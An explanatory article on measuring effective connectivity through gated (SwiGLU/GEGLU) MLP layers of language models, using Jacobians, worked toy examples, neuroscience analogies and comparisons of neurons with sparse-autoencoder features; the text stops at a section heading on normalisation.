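# Effective connectivity as a local measure of information flow through gated MLP layers in language models

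## Gated MLP layers and the idea of effective connectivity

Effective connectivity is the causal influence that one part of a network has on another. The term comes from neuroscience, where researchers first used it for nerve cells and later for whole regions of the brain. Some researchers now use it for artificial neural networks too. In a language model, it means how much one internal unit would have changed if another had been a little more active while the model processed a text.

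Most large language models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward layer (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP), which processes each position separately. In the Qwen3 models, the MLP layers hold most of the parameters in each block (Liu, Chen and colleagues, *Prox*, 2026). In most current models the MLP is gated, meaning that each neuron computes two values from the input and multiplies them. How much one value affects the neuron's output therefore depends on the other value, and so on the text.

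*A Path Already Walked* (2026) defines effective connectivity for gated MLPs, measuring the strength of a link as a squared derivative averaged over texts. The paper was written for a workshop on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs) at the machine-learning conference ICML. It reports no experiments on transformers, so evidence on how far to trust such numbers has to come from related work.

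### The residual stream and the gated layer

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to this vector, an early layer's contribution stays in the sum for all later layers to read, unless one of them adds the opposite.

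A gated MLP layer updates the residual stream in five steps. A toy layer with one neuron and a stream of two numbers is enough to show the arithmetic.

1. Normalise. The layer divides the vector by its overall size, in most current models its root mean square, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. The stream (7, 1) has a root mean square of 5, so with the constants set to 1 the normalised input x is (1.4, 0.2).
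2. Read twice. The neuron has two weight vectors, w_g and w_u, and takes the dot product of x with each. If w_g = (1, 3) and w_u = (2, 1), the gate reading is g = 2 and the value reading is u = 3.
3. Apply a nonlinear function φ to the gate reading only. The usual choices are SiLU(z) = z·sigmoid(z), where the sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. SiLU(2) is about 1.76.
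4. Multiply. The neuron's activation is a = φ(g)·u, here 5.28.
5. Write back. The layer multiplies the activation by the neuron's write vector, a column of the matrix known as the down projection, and adds the result to the residual stream. A write vector of (0.1, −0.2) adds (0.53, −1.06), and the stream becomes (7.53, −0.06).

A real layer does this for thousands of neurons at once and adds up everything they write.

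For large positive inputs, SiLU and GELU return nearly the input itself, and for large negative inputs they return nearly zero. In between, they dip slightly below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28 for SiLU. A strongly negative gate reading therefore shuts the neuron off almost completely, whatever the value reading is. The value branch has no such function, so its reading can be positive or negative, and when the gate is open the same neuron can push the residual stream either way along its write vector. Older, ungated layers are simpler. With ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, a neuron responds to a single direction in its input and is active whenever the input has a positive component along it, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains.

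Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit for convolutional language models, with a sigmoid on one of the two branches. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put the unit into the transformer's MLP, dropped the bias terms and tried other functions in place of the sigmoid. The version with SiLU, also known as Swish, is called SwiGLU, and the version with GELU is called GEGLU. The gated layers did better than the ordinary ones, but Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain beyond "divine benevolence". According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the gain is still poorly understood in theory.

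SwiGLU is now the most widely adopted variant. Liu and colleagues name Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) notes that Google's Gemma models use a GELU gate instead. The difference is small for connectivity, since it changes the function φ and its slope but not the two readings, the product or the write-back.

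An experiment in *Prox* shows how unevenly the neurons contribute at any one token. Liu and colleagues ranked the neurons by the size of their activations, kept only the top 30 per cent and skipped the rest. In most of the models they tested, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by less than 3 per cent. Earlier methods that chose neurons from the gate branch alone, or from the value branch alone, lost much more quality at high rates of skipping. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the partial information in a single branch. The comparison is imperfect, since those methods must compute one branch in full and so skip computation elsewhere, but the explanation fits the formula, in which a wide-open gate produces almost nothing if the value reading is close to zero.

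### Which units can influence which

The order of computation rules out most pairs of units from the start. All the neurons of an MLP layer read the same normalised vector, and none of them reads another's activation. At a given token they work in parallel and cannot affect one another. Nor can a later layer affect an earlier one, or a later token an earlier one, during a single pass through the model. (When a model generates text, the token it picks re-enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. Late layers do reach early ones in that way, but only by way of the chosen token.)

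An edge is a number for the influence of one chosen unit on another. Around an MLP layer four sorts of edge remain possible:

- From an input direction to a neuron. A direction is any fixed combination of the residual stream's coordinates, for instance one that tracks whether the text is in French. Pushing the stream along it changes g, u or both, and the effect on the neuron depends on where g and u already stood.
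- From a neuron to an output direction. Here the write vector settles everything. In the toy layer one extra unit of activation adds 0.1 to the first coordinate of the stream, on every text.
- From an input feature to an output feature, across the whole layer. A feature in this sense is a direction to which researchers have attached a meaning. The influence is a sum over all neurons of what each one picks up and passes on, and the contributions can cancel.
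- From a neuron in an earlier layer to a neuron in a later one. The earlier neuron writes into the residual stream and the later one reads from it. Layers in between may pick up the change and pass it on as well, and attention may carry it to other tokens.

The second item no longer depends on the text. As long as the model adds the MLP's output to the stream without normalising it again, we can determine a neuron's immediate effect on the stream from the weights. The difficulty is in determining how the stream affects the neuron.

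Normalisation complicates this because the layer divides by the size of the whole vector, so each normalised coordinate depends on all the coordinates of the stream. If an earlier layer raises the second coordinate of the toy stream from 1 to 7, the stream becomes (7, 7), its root mean square rises to 7, and the normalised input becomes (1, 1). The first coordinate of x drops from 1.4 to 1 even though the first coordinate of the stream has not changed.

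### Three kinds of connectivity

Neuroscientists distinguish three senses of "connection". McIntosh (2010) traces two of them, functional and effective connectivity, to 1987 work by Aertsen and colleagues on electrical recordings from several nerve cells at once. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, brought both terms into brain imaging in papers published in 1993 and 1994, and reviewed the distinction at length in *Functional and Effective Connectivity* (2011).

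Functional connectivity is a statistical dependence between activities at different places, such as a correlation over time. Effective connectivity is the directed influence of one region on another. Friston (2009) notes in *Causal Modelling and Brain Connectivity in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* that a correlation can be computed directly from the data, while measuring effective connectivity requires a model of how the influence comes about. A third kind, structural connectivity, is the physical wiring, which Zeidman, Jafarian and colleagues (2019) describe in *A guide to group effective connectivity analysis, part 1* as white matter tracts and synaptic connections.

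*A Path Already Walked* gives each of these a counterpart in the transformer. Structural connectivity corresponds to the weights, and functional connectivity corresponds to correlations between activations. Effective connectivity corresponds to patching, in which a researcher replaces an activation with another value and observes what changes downstream, or to an approximation of patching that uses derivatives. Existing interpretability work already falls into these categories. For example, the method in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* is structural because it uses only the weights. It compares the directions a neuron reads with the direction it writes to see whether the neuron strengthens what it responds to or removes it.

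Structural, functional and effective connectivity can differ greatly in a gated network. Two neurons in the same layer with nearly identical weights have activations that rise and fall together on every text, so their functional connectivity is close to its maximum, but switching one off has no effect on the other at the same token. An early neuron has a strong structural link to a later one if its write vector lines up with the later neuron's value weights w_u and has no component along its gate weights w_g. But on any text where the later neuron's gate reading is far below zero, almost nothing passes through that link.

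A neuron can also influence another without being correlated with it. Suppose the early neuron feeds the later neuron's gate branch. Opening the gate raises the later neuron's activation when its value reading is positive and lowers it when the value reading is negative. If these cases balance over a set of texts, the correlation between the neurons may be close to zero, even though the early neuron strongly affects the later one on nearly every text. An average of signed influences would vanish too. This is one reason to square the derivative before averaging, although squaring loses the sign.

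### How neuroscientists infer effective connectivity

Effective connectivity in the brain usually can't be observed directly. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records changes in blood supply, which typically peak about four seconds after a burst of neural activity, and this delay varies between regions. As Friston points out, activity that spreads from one region to a second can therefore show up in the second region first. Anyone who inferred causes from the order of the signals would then get the direction backwards.

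The standard remedy is dynamic causal modelling (DCM), which Friston, Harrison and Penny introduced in *Dynamic causal modelling* (2003). A researcher writes down equations for how the regions drive one another and for how neural activity turns into the recorded signal, and then searches for the connection strengths that best explain the data without straying too far from prior expectations. In its basic, bilinear form the neural part is

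dz/dt = (A + s₁B₁ + s₂B₂ + …)z + Cs

where z is the vector of activities in the regions and s₁, s₂ and so on are conditions that the experimenter controls, such as the type of stimulus. The matrix A holds the baseline strength of every connection, each matrix B holds the change in those strengths under one condition, and C holds the direct effect of the conditions on the regions. If A contains 0.4 for some connection and B₁ contains 0.3, the strength is 0.4 per second with the first condition off and 0.7 with it on. "Bilinear" refers to the product of s and z, through which an input changes the strength of a connection between two other things.

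The effect can be large, even though the anatomy presumably stays the same between trials. In Zeidman and colleagues' worked example, a language experiment, one participant's left ventral frontal region inhibited itself at an estimated 0.17 per second while pictures were on the screen and 4.40 per second while words were. By the model's estimate, activity in the region took 4.08 seconds to fall by half with pictures and 0.16 seconds with words. (To keep a region's connection to itself inhibitory, they multiply the baseline by a factor for each condition instead of adding a term, as the basic form does.)

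How reliable these figures are depends on the model used to estimate them. In the same experiment, the fitted models explained on average about 17 per cent of the variance in the signals. Zeidman and colleagues found this unsurprising because they had left the rest periods and the control task out of the model. David and colleagues carried out a stronger check in epileptic rats, recording electrical activity as well as fMRI, which gave them independent evidence of where the seizures started. According to Friston, the analysis located the origin correctly only when it included a proper model of the blood response in each region.

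The bilinear form cannot express a connection between two regions that depends on the activity of a third, because its modulating inputs come from the experimenter. This limitation is directly relevant to gated MLPs. Stephan, Kasper and colleagues (2008), in *Nonlinear dynamic causal models for fMRI*, added a term for this kind of dependence. In data from people attending to motion, the stronger response of the motion area V5 was best explained by activity in the posterior parietal cortex gating the connection from the primary visual area V1 to V5. The nonlinear model had higher model evidence than the bilinear one in this experiment and in a second, in which the two eyes saw competing images.

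A gated neuron has the same arrangement on a smaller scale. With the same weights, each extra unit of the value reading adds 1.76 to the activation when the gate reading is 2, and subtracts 0.24 when the gate reading is −2. The nonlinear version of DCM is the closer match because both readings come from the network's own state. State-dependent coupling was a familiar problem in neuroscience well before SwiGLU existed. However, the strengths in DCM are rates at which activity changes over time, whereas an MLP layer computes its output in one step. The gate and value branches also take the same vector as input, so a change along most input directions affects both, whereas in the brain example the gating region and the region it gates are separate places.

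### Derivatives, Jacobians and interventions

Anyone with a transformer's weights can record every activation exactly, rerun the same text while altering only one activation, and compute derivatives through any part of the network. A researcher can therefore measure influence in a transformer, whereas a neuroscientist has to infer it by accounting for the blood response and estimating hidden neural states. Four terms recur in the work on transformers, and the toy neuron, with g = 2 and u = 3, can be used to define them.

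A derivative is the rate at which an output changes with an input, for a very small change in the input. Raising u from 3 to 3.01 while holding g at 2 raises the activation by 0.0176, so the derivative of the activation with respect to u is 1.76. The derivative with respect to g is 3.27. A neuron can be sensitive to its inputs even when its activation is 0. If u were 0, the activation would be 0, but its derivative with respect to u would still be 1.76. The neurons that Liu and colleagues could skip with little loss are therefore not necessarily the ones with weak edges.

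A Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of several outputs with respect to several inputs, at one particular input. The toy neuron adds two numbers to the residual stream and has two readings, which gives a table of two rows and two columns:

| | per unit of g | per unit of u |
|---|---|---|
| first coordinate of the stream | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| second coordinate of the stream | −0.65 | −0.35 |

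Zeidman and colleagues note that the whole connectivity matrix of a dynamic causal model, the bracketed part of the equation above, is also a Jacobian. Each entry is the derivative of one region's rate of change with respect to another region's activity. Defining edge strength with derivatives is therefore close to what neuroscientists do, although they estimate the matrix by fitting a model, while in a transformer a computer can calculate it.

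An intervention sets a quantity to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. Setting the toy neuron's gate reading to 0 while keeping the value reading at 3 changes the activation from 5.28 to 0, so the finite effect of the intervention is −5.28. Patching is an intervention that takes the chosen value from another run of the model, for instance on a text with one word changed.

"Local" describes a quantity that holds at one input and in its immediate neighbourhood. The derivative of 3.27 is local, so its predictions get worse as the step grows. For a step from g = 2 to g = 1.9, it predicts a change in the activation of −0.327, and the true change is −0.326. For a step to g = 0, it predicts −6.54, and the true change is −5.28. For a step to g = −2, which closes the gate, it predicts −13.09, more than twice the true change of −6.00. *A Path Already Walked* therefore calls its measure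 a local proxy for effective connectivity and "not an intervention".

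## Defining the edge before measuring it

*A Path Already Walked* defines the strength of the edge from an upstream component A to a downstream component B as

EC(A→B) = average over prompts of ‖J‖²

where J is the Jacobian of B's values with respect to A's, and ‖J‖² is the sum of its squared entries. For two single units this is the average squared derivative of the previous section. The formula leaves a lot open, including what counts as a component, on what scale to measure it and which prompts to average over. Different answers give different maps of the same layer.

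The paper therefore proposes a "graph contract", a list of choices that a researcher states before drawing conclusions from a map of edges:

- the components that serve as nodes;
- the rule that turns a signed, directed effect into an edge strength;
- the prompts, and the statistic that combines results across prompts and tokens;
- the threshold, if any, below which an edge counts as absent;
- the null model, a randomised network used for comparison;
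- the behaviour that the map is supposed to predict.

Without these, the paper argues, a claim about the shape of the network mostly reflects how someone prepared the data. The checklist has little on the scale of interventions, which matters a great deal in a gated layer. The definition refers to "declared intervention coordinates" but gives no rule for choosing their scale.

### Neurons or learned features

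Neurons are the obvious units because they are already part of the model, their derivatives are exact, and everyone who studies the same model has the same set. The usual objection is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things (they are polysemantic), so an edge into one is hard to interpret. The common alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to express an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Ideally, each direction, or feature, has a single meaning.

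Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether neurons are a worse choice than SAE features. Their main task was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, with four sentence templates. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each template, they ranked units by estimated influence on 300 pairs of sentences, kept the top units and fixed the others at their average activation. They then measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb form remained on 40 held-out pairs. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it, so neurons performed about as well as SAE features.

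Neurons did worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the coordinates of the MLP's output, after the down projection, instead of the neurons' activations. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by switching from integrated gradients, which average a gradient over several steps, to relevance patching, which modifies the gradient. So the number of units a circuit needs depends on the estimator as well as on the units. Tests on two Gemma 2 models gave similar results, but all of this evidence concerns one grammatical skill. In a separate case study, on the capital of the state containing Dallas, the circuit had 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

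SAE features pose their own problem because there is no single list of them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For instance, the 1,536-feature dictionary had a feature for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-feature one.

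Many features in larger dictionaries were compounds, so a larger dictionary was not strictly better. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary, which split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. The second SAE's features explained about 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so the decomposition is far from exact. Still, an influence that appears as one edge from "Einstein" in a large dictionary may appear as several edges in a small one. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task.

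The choice of dictionary also changes how many edges a map needs. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of SAE on the same toy transformer of 216,000 parameters. They ranked the connections between features in an earlier and a later dictionary by strength, then measured how far the model's predictions drifted as they removed more of the weaker ones. A low score on this measure means a few connections carry most of the computation. "Staircase" SAEs, in which each layer's dictionary contains the features of all earlier layers plus some new ones, scored about 60 per cent better than ordinary SAEs across MLP blocks and 63 per cent better across whole transformer blocks.

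However, those figures are relative to the number of possible connections, which is larger for a staircase dictionary. On the absolute score for MLP blocks, the staircase SAEs did better in the first layer and worse in the other three. Fillingham and colleagues warn that inactive features can inflate the relative score, while the absolute score can favour small, densely connected dictionaries. They also tested SAEs trained to keep the derivatives between features small, which scored 8.5 per cent better than ordinary SAEs overall but worse in the first and last layers. The transformer was the same in every case, so a sparse map may reflect how the dictionary was trained as much as the model's computation.

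For derivative-based edges, the most direct evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is a learned stand-in for a whole MLP layer, with sparse features in place of neurons. In 13 openly available transcoders, many features had reading and writing directions close to those of a single neuron. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it replaces. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for matrices that are equal up to scale, was only about 0.3. Almost all of this agreement came from the neuron-like features, which reached the same 0.3 alone, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. A derivative taken through a transcoder is therefore a poor approximation of the derivative in the model.

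Those other features were also less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders of about 256,000 features that differed only in their random starting point, about 20,400 features in one had a close match in the other, and 12,600 of these were neuron-like. Transcoders did better than neurons on fine-grained concepts. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 76 per cent of cases, and the best neuron in almost none. Neurons are also easier to interpret at their highest activations than across their whole range, and neuron-like features are rare in early layers.

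Neurons are the better default for edges through a single gated layer, but a question about a specific concept may need features. In that case, the specification should name the dictionary, its size and the training run, and the researcher should compare the dictionary's Jacobian with the model's.

Shabalin and Piotrowski count each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. When the gate is wide open, φ(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g·u. A strongly positive activation then mainly reflects the input's component along w_u + w_g, and a strongly negative one its component along w_u − w_g. In the toy neuron, these directions are (3, 4) and (1, −2). Splitting a neuron by sign makes its meaning easier to describe, but its edge then switches from one unit to the other when the value reading crosses zero.

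### The scale of each unit

A neuron's activation has no natural unit of measurement. Suppose we multiply its value weights w_u by a number c and divide its write vector by c. The activation becomes c times larger, the write vector c times smaller, and the layer adds exactly what it added before. For the toy neuron and c = 10:

| | Original | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Value weights | (2, 1) | (20, 10) |
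| Activation | 5.28 | 52.8 |
| Write vector | (0.1, −0.2) | (0.01, −0.02) |
| Added to the stream | (0.53, −1.06) | (0.53, −1.06) |
| Squared edge from the first input coordinate to the neuron | 46.2 | 4,620 |
| The same edge times the squared length of the write vector | 2.31 | 2.31 |

The edge comes from the derivatives in the previous section. A small increase in the first coordinate of the normalised input raises g by the same amount and u by twice as much, so the activation grows at a rate of 3.27 + 2 × 1.76, or about 6.8. Rescaling makes this rate ten times larger and its square 100 times larger without changing the model's output. The square of an edge leaving the neuron becomes 100 times smaller, so a squared edge between two neurons depends on the arbitrary scale of both.

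The symmetry is exact for every gated layer with a linear value branch, including those with a GELU gate. It does not extend to the gate weights, because doubling g does not double φ(g). The factor c can also be negative. With c = −1, the activation and the write vector both change sign and the layer's output stays the same, so the sign of an edge into a neuron is as arbitrary as its size. Rescaling also changes the reading directions used to match neurons with transcoder features. With c = 10, the toy neuron's w_u + w_g changes direction, from (3, 4) to (21, 13).

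Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, measured how rescaling neurons changes their gradient rankings in TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters. In each of three layers, Kim ranked all 5,632 neurons by the size of their gradients, rescaled them by factors between 0.125 and 10, confirmed that the predicted tokens did not change, and ranked the neurons again. A median of 35 per cent of the top 128 neurons stayed in the top 128. When Kim first rescaled every neuron so that its value weights and write vector had equal length, the two rankings agreed completely.

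Kim measured gradients of the model's loss with respect to its weights and did not measure edges between units. Kim notes that the same argument applies to activations whenever the rescaling changes them. Kim also deliberately used large rescaling factors. In eight public models, Kim found only mild imbalance, with correcting factors between 0.84 and 1.08, but these results were for pairs of attention weights in text encoders and an image model. It is still unknown how uneven the scales of SwiGLU neurons are in ordinary language models. Some compression methods rescale paired weights on purpose, so a compressed copy of a model could give a different ranking of edges even if it computed the same function.

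One remedy is to multiply the squared edge by the squared length of the write vector, as in the last row of the table. This gives the neuron's effect on the residual stream, in which c cancels. *A Path Already Walked* likewise notes that a measure of transmission into the stream has to include the down projection. SAEs have the same freedom of scale, and researchers often remove it by giving every feature's output direction a length of 1, as Leask and colleagues describe. The remedy assumes that a change of a given length in the stream matters equally in every direction. Later layers may ignore some directions and amplify others, in which case a neuron that writes a long vector in an ignored direction will look more important than it is.

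The other remedy is to standardise both units by multiplying the derivative by the source's standard deviation over the prompts and dividing it by the target's. If these are 0.5 and 2 for the toy edge, the result is 6.8 × 0.5 / 2 = 1.7. After rescaling, it is still 68 × 0.5 / 20 = 1.7. This means that a typical variation in the source, extrapolated along the derivative, would move the target by 1.7 of its own typical variations. The method assumes that variation over the chosen prompts is the right scale for each unit. A new set of prompts can change the edge even if every derivative stays the same, and the edge into a neuron that hardly varies becomes very large.

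The source also needs a scale, and in a gated layer, setting one includes deciding how to treat normalisation. A researcher can change the raw stream and recompute its root mean square, as the model would, or hold the root mean square fixed, as Arora and colleagues do when they compute attributions. Per unit of the stream's first coordinate, the toy neuron's activation changes at a rate of +1.36 with the root mean square held fixed and −0.30 with it recomputed. The toy exaggerates the gap because nearly all of its stream lies along that coordinate, but the specification should still include which version is used.

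### Prompts and token positions

Because the gate depends on the text, an edge is always defined over a set of prompts. An edge measured on a narrow set, such as the agreement templates, is easy to interpret but may not hold for other text. Using pairs of sentences that differ in one respect makes interpretation easier still, because comparing the two runs isolates the property of interest. An edge measured on a broad sample of ordinary text describes the neuron's general use but can hide a rare, strong connection.

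Selecting prompts on which the neuron is highly active would make the edge easier to interpret, because neurons are easiest to interpret at their highest activations. But it would exclude every text on which the neuron's activation is low but sensitive to changes in its input, such as one where the gate is open and the value reading is zero.

Token position matters in a similar way. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at different tokens as separate nodes. That suits tasks where the subject comes early and the verb late, since information about grammatical number has to travel between them. Averaging over positions gives a smaller map but dilutes edges that are strong at only a few tokens. If a squared edge is 5 at the last of ten tokens and 0 at the others, its average is 0.5, the same as for a squared edge of 0.5 at every token. *A Path Already Walked* also recommends keeping discovery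 separate from validation, so some prompts should stay out of the calculation until the map is finished.

### Direct or total effect

If neuron A influences neuron C in a later layer, part of the influence may pass through a neuron B in between. Suppose the derivative from A to B is 2, from B to C is 3, and from A directly to C is 1. The direct effect of A on C is then 1, and the total effect is 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

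A researcher needs the total effect to predict how changing A will affect C. Using it as the edge from A to C is misleading if the map also contains B, because adding up the paths from A to C then counts the route through B twice. Direct effects avoid this, but they depend on which nodes the map includes. If the researcher leaves B off the map without holding it fixed, the edge from A to C has to include the effect that passes through B.

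Arora and colleagues computed both direct and total effects among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons. To get the direct effects, they blocked the gradient at the MLP layers in between, which treats those layers' outputs as constant but still lets influence pass through attention. With about 100,000 direct edges, the circuit preserved more than 80 per cent of the model's preference for the right verb form. Total effects did worse on the same task. The arithmetic and this experiment both support using direct effects for a map of edges. Within a single MLP layer, direct and total effects are the same, because no other neuron lies between the layer's input and a given neuron.

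### Signs and averages

Suppose the derivative from one unit to another is +1 on one prompt and −1 on a second. The average derivative is 0, while the average of the squares is 1. An edge into a gate branch can easily behave this way. The average square shows whether the source affects the target at all, and the signed average shows whether that effect has a consistent direction.

Squaring loses the sign and also gives great weight to rare large values. A derivative that is 10 on one prompt in 100 and 0 on the rest has an average square of 1, the same as a derivative that is 1 on every prompt. Fillingham and colleagues rank connections by the root mean square of the attributions, which restores the original units but gives the same order as the mean square. The average absolute value is less sensitive to outliers, and is 0.1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

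*A Path Already Walked* allows either converting to non-negative strengths or mapping positive and negative effects separately. A simpler solution is to report the signed average alongside the average square. The average square equals the square of the signed average plus the variance, so the pair shows how much of an edge is consistent and how much varies with the text. For a neuron, the signed average is meaningful only when multiplied by the write vector, because of the c = −1 symmetry.

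The order of operations also matters for an edge across the whole layer, from an input feature to an output feature. If one neuron contributes +3 to the derivative and another contributes −3, the layer transmits nothing at that input. Adding the contributions before squaring correctly gives 0, while squaring each one before adding gives 18. The sum over neurons therefore has to come first, then the square, then the average over prompts.

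### A specification for one layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons in a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B respond to whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The source is a single direction in the residual stream, with its position along that direction called s. For a neuron with activation a and write vector d, the edge is

average over prompts of (∂a/∂s)² · ‖d‖²

One unit of s is the average difference between the plural and singular versions of a sentence. On a single prompt, an edge of 0.04 would mean that, at the local rate, changing from singular to plural alters what the neuron writes by a vector of length 0.2. The table gives the rest of the definition.

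| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | The average plural-minus-singular difference in the stream just before the MLP |
| Targets | All 14,336 neurons of the layer, not split by sign |
| Scale | One average difference for the source; the write vector included for the target |
| Normalisation | Root mean square recomputed when the stream changes |
| Prompts | 300 pairs such as "The athlete/athletes that the managers like", both versions |
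| Position | The last token before the verb |
| Effect | Direct, which equals the total effect inside one layer |
| Sign and average | Average square; alongside it, the signed average of ∂a/∂s times the component of d along the source direction |
| Threshold | None; the neurons are ranked |
| Null model | The same calculation for random source directions of equal length |
| Behaviour to predict | Loss of preference for the right verb form on 40 held-out pairs, when the top-ranked neurons are held at their average activation |

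## Computing the edge from derivatives

The specification for Llama 3.1 8B depends on one quantity that changes with every text, the derivative of a neuron's activation with respect to the source. The definition in *A Path Already Walked* uses the sum of squared Jacobian entries, known as the squared Frobenius norm. The Jacobian of a neuron with respect to its entire input is a single row of derivatives, the neuron's gradient, which the rest of the calculation uses.

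### The gradient of a gated neuron

A neuron computes a = φ(g)·u, with g = w_g·x and u = w_u·x. A small change in the normalised input x moves both readings, so the product rule gives two terms:

∂a/∂x = φ′(g)·u·w_g + φ(g)·w_u

The first term is the contribution through the gate branch. Its size depends on the value reading and on φ′(g), the slope of φ at the current gate reading g. The second term is the contribution through the value branch, and its size depends on the gate's output φ(g). For SiLU, φ′(g) = σ(g)·(1 + g·(1 − σ(g))), where σ is the sigmoid.

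The squared length of the gradient measures how sensitive the neuron is to its input as a whole. Multiplying it out gives

‖∂a/∂x‖² = φ′(g)²u²‖w_g‖² + 2φ′(g)φ(g)u·c + φ(g)²‖w_u‖²

where c = w_g·w_u. The outer terms belong to the gate branch and the value branch. The cross-term in the middle appears when the two reading vectors overlap, because a change along their common direction then moves both readings at once.

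For a SiLU neuron with g = 1, u = 2 and reading vectors of length 1, φ(1) is 0.731, the slope φ′(1) is 0.928 and the activation is 1.462. The gate term is 3.44, the value term is 0.53, and the cross-term is 2.71 times c. If the reading vectors are orthogonal, c is 0 and the squared norm is 3.98. The squared norm is 5.33 when c = 0.5 and 2.62 when c = −0.5. A GELU gate would give 5.40 instead of 3.98 in the orthogonal case, because its slope and value at 1 are both larger.

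The rescaling symmetry leaves the sign of w_u arbitrary, so the sign of c is not meaningful by itself. Flipping the sign of w_u reverses the signs of both c and u, which leaves the cross-term unchanged. The cross-term increases the norm when u and c have the same sign and reduces it when their signs differ.

### From overall sensitivity to one edge

The norm covers changes in every direction of the input, while an edge concerns a single source direction v. The derivative along v is the dot product of the gradient with v:

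∂a/∂s = φ′(g)·u·(w_g·v) + φ(g)·(w_u·v)

Suppose v has length 1, with w_g·v = 0.5 and w_u·v = −0.4. In the example neuron, the gate branch contributes 0.928 and the value branch −0.292, for a derivative of 0.635. Its square is 0.40, about a tenth of the squared norm for orthogonal reading vectors. If w_u·v were +0.4, the contributions would add and the square would be 1.49. For a random direction in a stream of 4,096 coordinates, the average square would be 3.98/4,096, or about 0.001. A large norm is therefore weak evidence that a particular source has an edge into the neuron.

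The same weights and source direction give very different derivatives on different texts. The table shows the example neuron, with c = 0, in four states.

| Gate reading g | Value reading u | Activation | Squared norm | Derivative along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.46 | 3.98 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 | −0.292 |
| 5 | 2 | 9.93 | 28.88 | −0.960 |
| −2 | 2 | −0.48 | 0.09 | 0.005 |

The third row differs from the first only in that the gate is more open, but the derivative has the opposite sign. The sign changes because the source affects the gate and value branches in opposite directions, and in the third row the value branch has the larger effect. In the last row, the gate is nearly shut and the source has almost no influence.

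The average of the four squared derivatives is 0.353, whereas the average of the derivatives is −0.153, which squares to 0.023. This difference affects the reuse of published Jacobians, because several projects average the matrix before doing anything else with it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses a matrix that Gurnee and colleagues defined as the average Jacobian from one layer's residual stream to the final layer's, taken over prompts and over pairs of a token and the same or a later token. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) averages exact Jacobians entry by entry in four models, over 96 prompts ranging from Swahili encyclopaedia articles to database code. Such an average is useful for studying what an activation tends to promote across contexts, but squaring its entries does not recover the edge and would miss 93 per cent of it in this example.

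### The Jacobian of the whole layer

Each neuron multiplies its activation by its write vector, so the derivatives for the whole layer are the neurons' gradients combined through the down projection. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, use this form:

J = W_down [diag(φ(g)) W_up + diag(φ′(g)u) W_gate]

W_gate and W_up hold the neurons' gate and value weights, one neuron per row, and W_down holds their write vectors as columns. The matrix diag(…) multiplies each neuron's row by that neuron's number. Each row of the bracketed matrix is therefore one neuron's gradient, and multiplying by W_down sums the neurons' contributions to the output. In Llama 3.1 8B, J is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with about 16.8 million entries per token, each a sum over 14,336 neurons.

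For an edge from an input feature v to an output feature r, the derivative is r·(Jv). If the example neuron's write vector has a component of 0.3 along r, the neuron contributes 0.3 × 0.635 ≈ 0.19 to this derivative. The researcher adds the contributions of the other neurons and then squares the total.

J describes what the layer adds to the stream. The stream also carries its old contents forward, so the Jacobian from the stream before the layer to the stream after it includes an identity matrix, which adds 1 to each coordinate's effect on itself. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the size of this contribution in complete blocks of Llama 3.1 8B, including both attention and MLP. Subtracting the identity left a matrix with 96 per cent of the full Jacobian's Frobenius norm in early blocks but only 52 per cent in late ones. A map that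 includes the identity will therefore show strong edges from each coordinate to itself in late layers, whatever those layers have learned.

### Normalisation and edges between layers

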